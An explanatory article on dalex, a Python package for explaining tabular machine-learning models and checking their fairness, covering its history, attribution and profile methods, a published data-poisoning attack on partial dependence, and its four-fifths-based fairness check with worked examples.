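# dalex: a Python package for explaining machine-learning models and checking their fairness

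## What is dalex, and why was it built?

dalex is a free, open-source Python package for examining predictive models that someone has already trained. It comes from MI².AI, a research group in Warsaw. A typical user might be an analyst at a bank who has a table of past loan applicants, one row per person, with columns for age, income and loan size and a last column for who repaid. The analyst trains a model on the table with an ordinary machine-learning library such as scikit-learn, then passes the model and the table to dalex, which wraps them in one object called the Explainer. After that, a line or two of code is enough to find out which columns raised one applicant's predicted risk, which columns matter most across all applicants, or whether the model wrongly rejects women more often than men. The results come back as tables and interactive charts, and a browser dashboard called Arena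 can show them for several models side by side.

Each row of such a table is an observation. In a black-box model, such as a neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees, the path from inputs to output is too complex for a person to follow. dalex's own methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the rows that go into a model and the numbers that come out, so the same code works for a neural network and a simple linear formula.

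A predict-level explanation concerns a model's prediction for one observation, and a model-level explanation concerns its behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can disagree and both be right. *DALEX* (Biecek, 2018), the paper on the R package that dalex descends from, gives the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂. For an observation at (0, 0), raising x₁ from 0 to 10 doesn't change the prediction because x₂ is still zero, so a predict-level explanation would show that x₁ has no effect there. But where x₂ is 5, every extra unit of x₁ adds 5 to the prediction, so x₁ matters a great deal over a varied dataset.

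The same paper limits the approach to models of the form M : ℝᵖ → ℝ, which take p input values and return one number. The Python package also expects one number per row. According to the changelog in PyPI's *dalex*, the package's page on the main index of Python software, the Explainer has warned users since September 2020 if their prediction function does not return a plain one-dimensional array. A model that predicts a house price or a probability of default fits this form, but a chat model used to generate replies does not, because it returns text.

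### From R to Python

Przemysław Biecek released DALEX ("moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation") in February 2018 for R, a programming language popular with statisticians. His argument for it started from a trade-off many researchers believe in, that the most flexible models tend to be the most accurate but have too many parameters for an ordinary person to follow. In many fields, he wrote, people cannot give up understanding for accuracy, because the law requires an explanation, users need one, or opaque models lead to unfair decisions.

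The project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *DALEX*, expresses this as three requirements for every prediction. People should be able to learn which variables affected it and how strongly, how it would change if the inputs changed, and how strong the evidence behind it is. One way to meet these requirements is to use only transparent models, such as linear regression or decision trees, but they often perform worse. DALEX instead explains any model after it has been built, though the README acknowledges that such explanations are approximate.

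An R package was awkward for people who build models in Python. Biecek's group had made two tools to connect the languages, DALEXtra and pyDALEX, but each required a working installation of both R and Python (Biecek, 2020, *XAI in Python with dalex*). Wojciech Kretowicz and Hubert Baniecki therefore rewrote the package in Python from scratch, keeping the functions and design of the R original. They released it on 10 April 2020 as version 0.1.3, which already included the Explainer and the core methods for both levels of explanation.

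Other members of the group wrote the later parts. PyPI's changelog credits each new module to a GitHub handle that matches a name in Ecosyste.ms' list of contributors. Jakub Wiśniewski, then a data science student, wrote the fairness module. Piotr Piątyszek wrote the module that feeds the Arena dashboard. An R package by Piątyszek and Biecek, *Arena for the Exploration and Comparison of any ML Models*, does the same for R users. Mateusz Krzyziński and Artur Żółkowski wrote the aspect module, which explains groups of related columns together.

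### "Opaqueness debt" and the aims of the 2021 paper

The Python package soon had a wider purpose than its R ancestor. In *dalex*, an article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2021) describe a problem they call "opaqueness debt". The name recalls technical debt, software engineers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. A team that deploys a model it does not understand gets predictions at once but can later face three problems: the model may discriminate against a group without anyone noticing, other people may be unable to reproduce its results, or its performance may fall because of data drift, which occurs when new data no longer resemble the data the model learned from.

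dalex does not address these three costs equally well. Discrimination has a whole module. For reproducibility the help is narrower: a user can save an Explainer to a file and fix the random seed, so that a colleague who repeats an explanation gets the same numbers, but this does nothing to make the training of the model repeatable. For drift, the changelog records no dedicated tool at all. A user who worries about it has to recompute performance and explanations on newer data and compare them with the old ones.

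In their December 2020 preprint of the same title, Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2020) say their primary objective is to combine explainability, fairness and interactivity. They emphasize interactivity because they see model exploration as a dialogue between a person and a model. They divide the package into six pillars: the Explainer, a consistent set of methods for results and plots, predict-level explanations, model-level explanations, fairness checks, and the Arena dashboard.

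### dalex among other libraries

Tools for explaining models, checking their fairness and exploring them interactively already existed in 2020, and Baniecki and colleagues list several available in Python. lime and shap each implement one well-known way of explaining predictions, while alibi, interpret and IBM's aix360 collect several explanation methods. IBM's aif360 and Microsoft's fairlearn covered fairness, and Google's What-If Tool offered an interactive dashboard. Baniecki and colleagues found no common layer that joined such methods to each other and to the many libraries people use to train models.

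That is a fair description of most of the field, but dalex was not quite alone. According to the preprint, interpret and fairlearn already partly covered dashboards. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) also describes FAT-Forensics, a Python toolkit for fairness, accountability and transparency that includes methods for detecting bias.

A more detailed comparison appeared in 2021. Darias, Díaz-Agudo and Recio-Garcia, in *A Systematic Review on Model-agnostic XAI Libraries*, tried five libraries on one task, predicting cervical cancer from 858 patient records, and noted which of seven explanation methods each library offered:

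- **LIME** fits a simple linear model to the predictions in the neighbourhood of one observation.
- **SHAP** divides a prediction among the input columns.
- **Partial dependence** plots the average prediction as one column varies.
- **ALE** (accumulated local effects) serves the same purpose but copes better with correlated columns.
- **Anchors** are if-then rules that are enough to fix a prediction. In the cancer data, one rule was that a patient aged 31 or under with no sexually transmitted disease gets a "healthy" prediction, with 97% precision.
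- **Counterfactuals** are changes to the inputs that would flip a prediction. For one patient whom the model classed as having cancer, a single pregnancy and 24.7 years of smoking instead of 37 would have been enough.
- **CEM** (the contrastive explanation method) looks for the features whose presence or absence a prediction depends on.

| Library | Methods offered in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Alibi | Anchors, SHAP, ALE, counterfactuals, CEM |
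| dalex | LIME, SHAP, partial dependence, ALE |
| Interpret | LIME, SHAP, partial dependence |
| AIX360 | LIME, SHAP, CEM |
| DiCE | Counterfactuals |

Darias and colleagues put Interpret first, mainly for its ease of use and its built-in dashboard, and saw few reasons to choose dalex over it beyond the ALE plots. They call these opinions subjective, and the verdict does depend heavily on what they chose to count. Fairness was not one of their criteria, although they mention that dalex can measure it. They credit dalex with no interactivity of its own, yet elsewhere in the same paper they describe Arena as allowing "interactive exploration". So the review is a decent guide to which methods each library had, and a poor test of the combination that dalex's developers were aiming for. (It is no guide to cervical cancer either. Only 6% of the patients had the disease, and the random forest under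 explanation was right 88.8% of the time, which is worse than calling everyone healthy.)

dalex still has the gap that the review found. Its changelog up to January 2026 lists no method for generating counterfactuals, so an analyst who wants to tell a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision needs either a second library or trial and error with dalex's what-if charts.

Fairness tools and explanation tools still tend to be separate. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) lists AIF360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool under their own heading. AIF360 measures and mitigates bias, Fairlearn assesses and improves fairness, and the What-If Tool lets users explore a model's fairness and behaviour interactively. In 2026, dalex's clearest competition is in dashboards. *oegedijk/explainerdashboard* (2026), a package that builds interactive dashboards for explaining models, reached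 version 0.5.2 in January and supports Python 3.10 to 3.13. Shapash, from the French insurer MAIF, also has a web app, and its latest listed release computes classification errors faster on large datasets, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github MAIF/shapash 2.8.0*.

### Releases and maintenance

Nearly everything in dalex today arrived in the seventeen months after the first release. PyPI gives these dates:

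| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.3 | 10 April 2020 | First release, with the Explainer |
| 0.2.1 | 31 August 2020 | Access to shap and lime from within dalex |
| 0.3.0 | 26 October 2020 | Fairness module |
| 0.4.0 | 17 November 2020 | Arena module |
| 1.0.0 | 29 December 2020 | New module names and a settled interface |
| 1.1.0 | 18 April 2021 | Experimental fairness checks for regression models |
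| 1.3.0 | 17 July 2021 | Three techniques for reducing bias |
| 1.4.0 | 9 September 2021 | Aspect module |
| 1.5.0 | 7 September 2022 | Mostly maintenance; status moves from beta to stable |
| 1.8.0 | 20 January 2026 | Compatibility with newer Python libraries |

Version 0.2.1 fixed two errors that had produced wrong numbers, one in the SHAP contributions and one in the ALE profiles. Analyses from before September 2020 that rely on either are worth running again.

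The developers carried out some of their plans and seem to have dropped others. In *How to easily check if your Machine Learning model is fair?*, Wiśniewski (2020) promised methods for reducing bias, which were added about seven months later. He also named two long-term goals. One was fairness for regression models, which predict a quantity such as a price instead of a category, and experimental support for it came even sooner. The other was individual fairness, which roughly means that similar people should get similar predictions. The changelog doesn't mention individual fairness, or any module for security, safety, accountability or privacy, which the 2020 preprint had listed as the next steps.

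Since late 2021, work on dalex has mostly gone into keeping it running as the libraries it depends on change. It still gains small features, such as an option added in October 2024 to give some observations more weight when measuring which columns matter. Version 1.8.0, a typical release from this period, replaces pkg_resources, an outdated component that had started to break dalex, and moves to version 6 of the charting library plotly. It also requires a version of pandas, the standard Python library for tables, below 3.0, so it can't be installed in the same environment as pandas 3.

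In late September 2026, the newest release on PyPI was still 1.8.0. R Observatory's *DALEX* lists more recent updates to the R package: new functions for a variant of SHAP in July 2025 and another release, 2.5.4, on 15 July 2026. The R and Python versions share a code repository, which was last active on that same day and had 29 open issues in October.

The developers offer dalex through PyPI and conda-forge, a separate channel popular with scientists, but the conda-forge version has lagged behind. In June 2026, Anaconda's *dalex* page still offered version 1.7.0, from early 2024, which lacks the pkg_resources repair and the changes dalex needs to work with version 2 of numpy, Python's basic library for numerical arrays.

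## How does dalex explain a model's predictions?

Most of dalex's explanations come from changing some values in the data, running the model again and recording how its output changes. The methods differ in which values they change and how they average the results.

### The Explainer

A user starts by creating an Explainer. Only the model is required, but most methods also need `data`, a table of inputs without the outcome column, and `y`, the true outcomes.

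```python
import dalex as dx

explainer = dx.Explainer(model, data=X_test, y=y_test, label="Loan model")
parts = explainer.predict_parts(applicant)
parts.result    # the numbers, as a table
parts.plot()    # the same numbers, as a chart
```

Biecek and Burzykowski (2021) write in *Datasets and models*, a chapter of their book *Explanatory Model Analysis*, that the object then holds the model, the data and the outcomes, along with the model's predictions, the residuals (each true outcome minus its prediction), the functions that compute both, and a label for charts. In their documentation for version 1.4.0, Baniecki and colleagues show that dalex first checks the data and the outcomes, then any weights, then the model's class and label. It then looks for a prediction function, runs it on the data and computes the residuals.

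The prediction function needs the most care because a scikit-learn classifier can have two. `predict` returns a label such as 0 or 1, and `predict_proba` returns a probability for each class. dalex tries to infer the right one from the model's class, and it uses the probability for classifiers it recognizes. If the model is the last step of a scikit-learn pipeline, which chains data preparation and a model, dalex checks the class of that step.

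For a model that dalex doesn't recognise, or one whose inputs need preparing, the user passes a function that takes the model and a table and returns one number per row. In the course notebook *Materials towards Homework 4*, the function for a model from XGBoost, a library that builds models from many decision trees, converts text columns to categories and then returns the probability of the second class. A named function is best, because dalex can't save a lambda (Python's unnamed one-line function) along with the Explainer.

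dalex prints a short report as it goes. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fitted to 2,207 people aboard the Titanic, the predicted chances of survival run from 0.171 to 0.893 with a mean of 0.322, and the mean residual is about 0.00005. These lines are worth reading. If every prediction were exactly 0 or 1, dalex would probably have picked labels instead of probabilities. A mean residual far from zero could mean that `y` codes deaths as 1 while the model predicts survival. But the report can't show whether the data are new to the model. In the Titanic example they are the training data, which flatters the residuals, so a user who cares about unseen cases has to supply a test set.

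dalex returns each explanation as an object with a `result` table and a `plot` method. An analyst can sort or export the numbers from the table and redraw the chart without repeating the computation. Baniecki and colleagues note that `plot` also accepts several explanations at once, so it can show two models on the same axes.

### Dividing up one prediction

The method `predict_parts` estimates how much each column contributed to one prediction. For example, a model might have the formula f(a, b) = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, where a and b are independent and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. Its four possible outputs are f(0,0) = 10, f(0,1) = 12, f(1,0) = 14 and f(1,1) = 22, so the mean is 14.5. The prediction for an observation with a = 1 and b = 1 is 7.5 above the mean, and an attribution method has to divide that 7.5 between a and b.

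Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages*, introduced the break-down method. It starts from the average prediction over the dataset, writes the observation's value for one column into every row, and averages again. The change is that column's contribution. It then does the same with the next column, keeping the earlier ones fixed, until every row equals the observation. If m(S) is the average prediction after fixing the columns in a set S, the contribution of column j is

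Δ(j | S) = m(S ∪ {j}) − m(S),

where S holds the columns already fixed. The contributions always add up to the prediction minus the mean, but their sizes can depend on the order:

| Order | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| a first | 18 − 14.5 = 3.5 | 22 − 18 = 4 |
| b first | 22 − 17 = 5 | 17 − 14.5 = 2.5 |
| Average of both (Shapley) | 4.25 | 3.25 |

Both orders are valid. The term 6ab reaches its full value only when both inputs are 1, so whichever column comes second receives a larger share of it.

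On real data, changing the order of the variables can even change the sign of a contribution. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, another chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's book, gives an example using men and boys on the Titanic. Overall, 20.5% of males survived, but eleven of the twelve boys in second class did (91.7%). If class comes first, it contributes −7 percentage points, because only 13.5% of second-class males survived, and being a boy contributes +78.2. If age comes first, being a boy contributes +20.2 points, because 40.7% of all boys survived, and second class contributes +51. An analyst could therefore accurately report either that travelling second class lowered these boys' chances of survival or that it greatly raised them.

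dalex's default, `break_down_interactions`, tries to find such cases. It computes the effect of each column alone and of each pair, and defines the interaction of a pair as

I(i, j) = Δ({i, j} | ∅) − Δ(i | ∅) − Δ(j | ∅),

where ∅ means that no column is fixed yet. It then ranks single columns and interactions by absolute size and works down the list. An interaction that ranks above its own two columns gets a joint bar. This works well for "Johnny D", an eight-year-old first-class passenger whose ticket cost £72. First class alone raises his predicted survival by 0.185 and the fare alone raises it by 0.143, but together they add only 0.098. £72 was a high fare for the ship and a low one for first class. dalex therefore shows fare and class as one bar, worth 0.039 once age is fixed.

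The same rule misses the interaction in the two-variable example. I(a, b) is 7.5 − 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is smaller than either single effect, so the chart would show a at 3.5 and b at 4 without indicating that b's bar includes a share of the interaction. Users can make interactions appear more often with the `interaction_preference` setting. The search also uses no significance test, and Biecek and Burzykowski warn that it is prone to errors on small samples.

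Shapley values, which dalex computes with `type="shap"`, deal with order by averaging over it. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the columns are the players. With p columns there are p! possible orders, and the Shapley value of column j is

φ(j) = (1/p!) · Σ Δ(j | columns before j),

summed over all the orders. The chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* sets out the guarantees. The values add up to the prediction minus the mean, interchangeable columns get equal values, a column that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. The seven Titanic columns already have 5,040 orders, so dalex samples random ones. The default is 25 in the R package, and it was also 25 in version 1.4.0 of the Python one. That makes the results slightly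 random unless the user fixes the seed.

Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but it also hides the interaction. Johnny D's Shapley values are 0.025 for class and 0.014 for fare, which sum to 0.039, the same as the joint bar. These values don't show that both contributions change sign depending on the order. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, question how faithful separate contributions can be for models with interactions. It is sensible to compute both kinds of attribution and be suspicious of any column whose value differs much between them.

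### Asking "what if?"

`predict_profile` answers a simpler question: what would the model predict for this observation if one column had a different value? The curve is a ceteris paribus profile, Latin for "other things equal":

h(z) = f(x with column j set to z).

For the observation (1, 1), changing a from 0 to 1 raises the output from 12 to 22. For an observation with b = 0, the same change raises it only from 10 to 14. Without interactions, the profiles for different observations would all be parallel, so comparing them is a quick way to spot interactions.

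In *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, Biecek and Burzykowski stress that these curves describe the model rather than the world. A profile for a lung-cancer patient can show how the predicted survival changes when a different treatment is entered in the table, but predicting how the treatment would change the patient's actual survival requires a causal model.

### Explaining the whole model

`model_parts` measures how much a model relies on each column by permutation importance. dalex records the model's error, shuffles one column so that its values land in the wrong rows, and records the error again:

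importance(j) = L(y, f(X with column j shuffled)) − L(y, f(X)),

where L is a measure of error. By default dalex reports the first term, the error after shuffling, next to the error of the intact model; `type="difference"` does the subtraction. For regression, L is the root mean squared error. For classification it is 1 − AUC, where AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

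If the true outcomes in the two-variable example equal f exactly, the error before shuffling is zero. On a large dataset, shuffling a raises the error to √29, about 5.4, and shuffling b raises it to √17, about 4.1. So a matters more, though both numbers include the interaction between a and b. The changelog by Baniecki and colleagues lists a default sample of 1,000 rows, and version 1.4.0 averaged ten rounds of shuffling.

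`model_profile` shows the shape of a column's effect. Its default, partial dependence, is the average of the ceteris paribus profiles, as Biecek and Burzykowski explain in *Partial-dependence Profiles*:

PD(z) = (1/N) · Σᵢ f(xᵢ with column j set to z).

In the example, the curve for `a` rises from 11 to 18. This rise of 7 is the average of 4 (where `b` = 0) and 10 (where `b` = 1), so it doesn't match any actual observation. If the two effects had been −7 and +7, the curve would have been flat and `a` would have looked useless. Setting `geom="profiles"` in the plot method shows these differences by drawing the individual profiles behind the average. By default, dalex uses a sample of 300 rows here, which is quick but can miss rare groups.

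Four further tools need only a line each:

- `model_diagnostics` charts the residuals, to show where the model makes its largest errors.
- `model_surrogate` trains a small decision tree or linear model to imitate the black box.
- `type="shap_wrapper"` hands the Shapley calculation to the shap package, which has efficient algorithms for tree-based models.
- `predict_surrogate` runs LIME through the lime package.

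### Rows that could not exist

All the main methods described so far build artificial rows by fixing or shuffling a column, which is the most serious objection to them. When columns are correlated, many of these rows describe things that never occur. Biecek and Burzykowski give the example of flats, where a larger floor area usually means more rooms. A profile that varies only the number of rooms will include predicted prices for tiny flats with a great many rooms.

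The Titanic example contains an unrealistic row. "Henry" is a 47-year-old first-class passenger who paid £25 and has a predicted survival probability of 0.246. The highest listed value in his profile for class is 0.454, for "deck crew". That prediction keeps his £25 fare, but crew members have a fare of zero in this dataset.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that a and b are always equal in the two-variable example, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. A second model, g = 10 + 12a, then predicts 10 and 22 for these rows, just as f does. But the partial dependence of a rises by 7 for f and by 12 for g, and b has an effect only in f. These differences come entirely from the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. Break-down and Shapley values have the same problem, because dalex sets a to 1 in every row, including those where b is 0.

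One defense of the methods is that f and g are different functions, so a faithful account of the formula should distinguish between them. That is reasonable for a developer who is debugging a model or fears that the correlation will not hold in future data. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how the model treats the people it actually scores.

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which dalex computes with `type="accumulated"`, stay closer to the real data. At each value v of a column, the method takes observations that lie near v, measures how their predictions respond to a small step in that column, and averages the responses. It then adds the averages up along the axis:

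ALE(z) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = v] dv, from the lowest value of xⱼ to z.

For flats, ALE compares one room with two using only flats that have about one or two rooms. Its curve can differ from that of partial dependence. If a and b are always equal and can take any value between 0 and 1, the partial dependence of a in f is a straight line with slope 7. The ALE curve also rises by 7 in total, but its slope grows from 4 to 10 because observations with a high a also have a high b.

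dalex uses a bell-shaped weighting to decide which observations count as "near". *Effects and Importances of Model Ingredients*, the manual of a related R package, describes the `span` setting that controls the weighting's width. A wide setting includes distant rows again. The manual also explains that the ALE curve starts at zero unless the user centres it on the mean prediction, which the Python version 1.4.0 did by default. ALE still can't determine how to divide an effect between two columns that always move together. For a model that used only a, ALE would attribute the whole effect to a, even if the model's predictions on real rows matched those of f.

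The aspect module goes further and scores dependent columns together. It measures the dependence between each pair of columns, clusters the columns into a tree, and cuts the tree into groups called aspects. In version 1.4.0, columns shared an aspect by default if their dependence was at least 0.5. To score an aspect over the whole dataset, the module shuffles its columns together. To score aspects for one observation, it either copies the observation's values for randomly chosen aspects into sampled rows and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, or computes Shapley values with aspects as the players. A triplot repeats the scoring at every level of the tree, showing how importance changes as small groups merge into larger ones.

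Grouping resolves the comparison of f and g. With only (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the data, the mean prediction is 16, and the group {a, b} gets 22 − 16 = 6 for the observation (1, 1) under either model. The price is that the analyst learns nothing about a and b separately. That may be acceptable for floor area and rooms, but hardly for income and ethnicity. Columns in different aspects can also still be correlated, so some impossible rows remain. (There is a small practical snag as well: since version 1.8.0, dalex's full installation no longer includes ppscore, an optional library for the module, because ppscore requires a version of pandas below 2.0.)

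### Changing the explanation by changing the data

An explanation depends on the rows in `data` as well as on the model, so a dishonest developer can manipulate it by choosing which rows to supply. In the original two-variable example, the partial dependence of a rises by 4 plus 6 times the average of b, which is 7 for a balanced dataset. Without changing the model, the developer can reduce this to 4 by supplying only rows with b = 0, or increase it to 10 by supplying only rows with b = 1.

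*Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) automated this with two algorithms, which can alter any column except the one being explained. The first works for any model. It maintains a population of altered copies of the dataset, adds random noise to them, swaps columns between them, and keeps the copies whose curves are closest to the one the attacker wants. The second is faster, but it follows the gradient, so it needs a model whose gradient can be computed, such as a neural network.

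One test measured how far the curve for age in a heart-disease model could be pushed from the original. On a scaled measure of distance, the curve moved by an average of 11 for a network with one layer of 8 neurons and 134 for one with three layers of 128. With eight columns of pure noise added to the data, the averages were 16 and 311, the latter with a standard deviation of 283 between runs. More neurons didn't always make the curve easier to move, since the average for a single layer of 128 was only 6. Support vector machines and deep decision trees were also easy to fool, while random forests were harder to fool.

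The altered data can look similar to the original. For a support vector machine predicting heart attacks, changing two other columns could make the curve for age slope either upward or downward. Changing three columns could hide the model's dependence on sex or make it look suspicious. Across these four manipulations, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the original and altered distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, was between 0.021 and 0.027.

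Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that LIME and SHAP can also be manipulated, by building a biased classifier whose explanations look harmless. Their attack changes the model, whereas the attack on partial dependence changes only the data. Baniecki and colleagues left ALE for future work, so switching to ALE is not a proven defence.

They conclude that very complex models should not be explained with partial dependence. That seems too broad, because the attack only works if the auditor has no access to the original data, as they acknowledge. Their datasets were also small, and they held categorical columns fixed. An auditor can block this particular attack by collecting the background rows independently and building a new Explainer from them. Even without an attack, an unrepresentative sample can distort a curve by accident, though this is a milder problem. Repeating the profile on several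 samples is an easy way to check for this.

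## How does dalex decide whether a model is fair?

dalex's fairness check compares how often the model gives each group a favourable prediction and how often it is right about each group, then reduces the comparison to a one-sentence verdict. The check uses only predictions for people in the data, so it avoids the impossible rows that cause problems for dalex's explanations.

### Five scores and one rule

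Besides the Explainer, the user supplies a list of each person's group (the protected attribute) and the name of the privileged group, with which dalex compares the others. The protected attribute does not have to be one of the model's inputs, so an analyst who has removed sex from a model can still check its predictions by sex.

```python
fobject = explainer.model_fairness(protected=groups, privileged="male_old")
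fobject.fairness_check(epsilon=0.8)
```

The main check is for models that sort people into two classes. It treats a probability of 0.5 or more as a positive prediction, unless the user moves the cutoff. "Positive" should stand for the favourable outcome, such as "will repay the loan". Within each group, dalex counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN), which together make up the confusion matrix. Five scores follow from these counts:

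| Score | Formula | Meaning for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of good payers who get a loan |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of bad payers who get a loan |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of borrowers who repay |
| Accuracy (ACC) | (TP + TN) / everyone | Share of correct predictions |
| Statistical parity (STP) | (TP + FP) / everyone | Share of applicants who get a loan |

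dalex divides each group's score by the privileged group's score. If M is one of the five scores, a is the privileged group and ε is epsilon, every other group b has to satisfy

ε < M(b) / M(a) < 1/ε.

At the default epsilon of 0.8, the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. dalex then counts the scores that break this rule. If none do, it calls the model fair "in terms of checked fairness metrics". If one does, it reports that the model "cannot be called fair", but adds that this doesn't make it unfair. If two or more do, it calls the model "not fair".

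### The German credit case

Wiśniewski demonstrates the check on the German Credit Data, a standard dataset for sorting loan applicants into good and bad risks. He fits a decision tree, divides the applicants by sex and age, and names older men as the privileged group. The ratios are:

| Group | TPR | ACC | PPV | FPR | STP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 1.007 | 1.028 | 1.000 | **0.765** | 0.928 |
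| Younger women | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.880 | **0.775** | 0.860 |
| Younger men | 1.030 | 0.929 | 0.876 | 0.999 | 0.986 |

Only the false positive rate falls outside the limits, and it does so for two groups. Because dalex counts scores rather than groups, this is one breach and the verdict is inconclusive. Wiśniewski, however, considers the model unfair. Among applicants who are bad risks, older men are more likely than women to get a loan, which is an unusual kind of harm.

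The verdict depends heavily on epsilon. With epsilon at 0.75, the limits widen to 0.75 and 1.33, every ratio passes, and dalex calls the same tree fair. At 0.87, the statistical parity of younger women fails as well, and dalex calls the tree "not fair". A user could therefore get any of the three verdicts without changing the model. To judge a verdict, a reader needs to see the ratios and know whether the analyst chose epsilon before seeing them.

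### Why 0.8?

Wiśniewski argues that any boundary between fair and discriminatory differences is somewhat arbitrary, and that requiring a ratio of exactly 1 would be pointless because a model at 0.99 would fail. He chose 0.8 because he knew of no other concrete threshold for an acceptable amount of discrimination. The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection. Wiśniewski and Biecek (2022) quote the rule in *fairmodels*, their paper on an R package that uses the same limits. Under the rule, federal agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

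dalex stretches that rule a long way. The rule concerns selection rates, which correspond to statistical parity, and Wiśniewski and Biecek acknowledge that they extended it to the other scores. It fits some of them badly. Suppose that a model is right about 95% of men and 77% of women. The accuracy ratio is 0.81, so it passes, even though the model makes more than four times as many mistakes about women. For rare errors the same limits are strict: false positive rates of 2% and 3% give a ratio of 1.5 and a breach, for a difference of one percentage point.

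dalex also compares each group with a reference group the user names, while the US rule compares it with the group that has the highest selection rate. Suppose the named group has a selection rate of 50% and two others have 42% and 60%. Their ratios in dalex are 0.84 and 1.2, so both pass. Under the US rule, the group with the 42% rate would fail, because its rate is only 70% of the highest.

US agencies use the four-fifths rule to identify signs of adverse impact, not to settle whether an employer broke the law. Wiśniewski and Biecek note that the rule has caveats about sample size and about the boundary itself. They still call it "an excellent guideline", but advise users to check whether their own case needs different criteria. A threshold of 0.8 is a reasonable default for drawing attention to large gaps, but a "fair" verdict from dalex doesn't establish that a hiring model meets the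 US guidelines or the law elsewhere.

### Why a perfect model can fail

Suppose that 50% of men and 30% of women in a dataset repay their loans. A model that predicts every case correctly approves the same percentages, so its statistical parity ratio is 0.6. This is outside the limits, so dalex can't call the model fair. (The false positive rate is zero in both groups, so its ratio is undefined.) A perfect model's statistical parity ratio equals the ratio of the groups' real outcome rates, so the model fails whenever that ratio is outside the limits. Wiśniewski and Biecek point out that forcing such a model to satisfy statistical parity would make it less accurate.

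An imperfect model can do worse still, even if its error rates are identical for both groups. Let the model approve 80% of good payers and 20% of bad payers in each group, and let 50% of men and 20% of women be good payers. If p is the share of good payers, then

PPV = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR).

This gives 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, a ratio of 0.625. The model approves 50% of men and 32% of women, a ratio of 0.64. These two breaches make the verdict "not fair", even though male and female good payers are equally likely to get a loan, as are male and female bad payers.

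The example reflects a known conflict between three definitions of fairness, which Wiśniewski and Biecek take from the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*:

- **Independence:** the prediction doesn't depend on the group. Statistical parity tests this.
- **Separation:** among people with the same true outcome, the prediction doesn't depend on the group. Equal true and false positive rates test this.
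- **Sufficiency:** among people with the same prediction, the true outcome doesn't depend on the group. Equal positive predictive values test part of this.

Outside a few special cases, no two of the three criteria can hold exactly at the same time. Wiśniewski and Biecek illustrate the conflict with COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica judged it by separation, arguing that an innocent person's chance of being treated as guilty shouldn't depend on their group. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, judged it by sufficiency, which requires that a person the tool flags be equally likely to be innocent whatever their group.

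Epsilon's margin makes the conflict less severe, and a model can pass all five tests if outcome rates are similar. When the rates differ a lot, some breaches are unavoidable, so it makes more sense to choose the relevant definition first than to count breaches. Wiśniewski and Biecek allow for this choice, and they cite work on credit scoring that found separation the most suitable definition. By that standard, the one breach in the German case matters more than "one out of five" suggests, because equal false positive rates are one of the two conditions for separation.

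### Women, men and the Titanic

The University of Warsaw's *Materials towards Homework 6* (2022), a course notebook, runs the check on an XGBoost model that predicts who survived the Titanic. It names men as the privileged group. For women, the ratios are 4.56 for the true positive rate, 0.96 for accuracy, 1.29 for positive predictive value, 17.1 for the false positive rate and 11.6 for statistical parity. All of these except accuracy fail the check, so dalex labels the model "not fair".

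The counts behind these ratios can be recovered from the scores in the notebook. The test set has 169 women, of whom 118 survived, and 560 men, of whom 119 survived. The model predicts survival for 147 of the women and 42 of the men, so men, the group labelled "privileged", get far fewer favourable predictions. Even a perfect model would have a statistical parity ratio of about 3.3, but this one exaggerates the real difference. It misses 5 of the 118 women who survived but 94 of the 119 men who did.

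With two groups, the verdict is the same whichever one is named as privileged, because swapping them turns each ratio r into 1/r and the limits ε and 1/ε also swap places. The choice does affect how people read the result. The notebook reports "high bias towards the privileged group", which in ordinary English would mean that the model favours men. A tutorial for fairmodels, however, uses "bias towards" a group to mean bias against it. Bars on the left of the chart, where the unprivileged group's score is too low, indicate "bias towards" that group, and bars on the right indicate bias towards the privileged one.

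The R manual page *fairness_check* adds to the confusion by using "discrimination towards privileged group" for a case where the privileged group's true positive rate is more than 1.25 times the other group's. That case is a disadvantage for the unprivileged group. It is safer to ignore the phrase and read the ratio, always as the other group's score divided by the privileged group's. A higher score isn't always an advantage, though. A high positive predictive value can mean that members of a group need stronger evidence than others to get a favourable prediction.

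### Three ways to reduce bias

dalex has three functions for changing a model that fails. `reweight` gives each training row a weight that depends on its group and outcome:

w = P(group) · P(outcome) / P(group and outcome).

Each weight is the frequency a combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. With the proportions in the Titanic test set, women who survived would get a weight of 0.47, men who survived 1.53, women who died 2.24 and men who died 0.86. The user then retrains the model with these weights.

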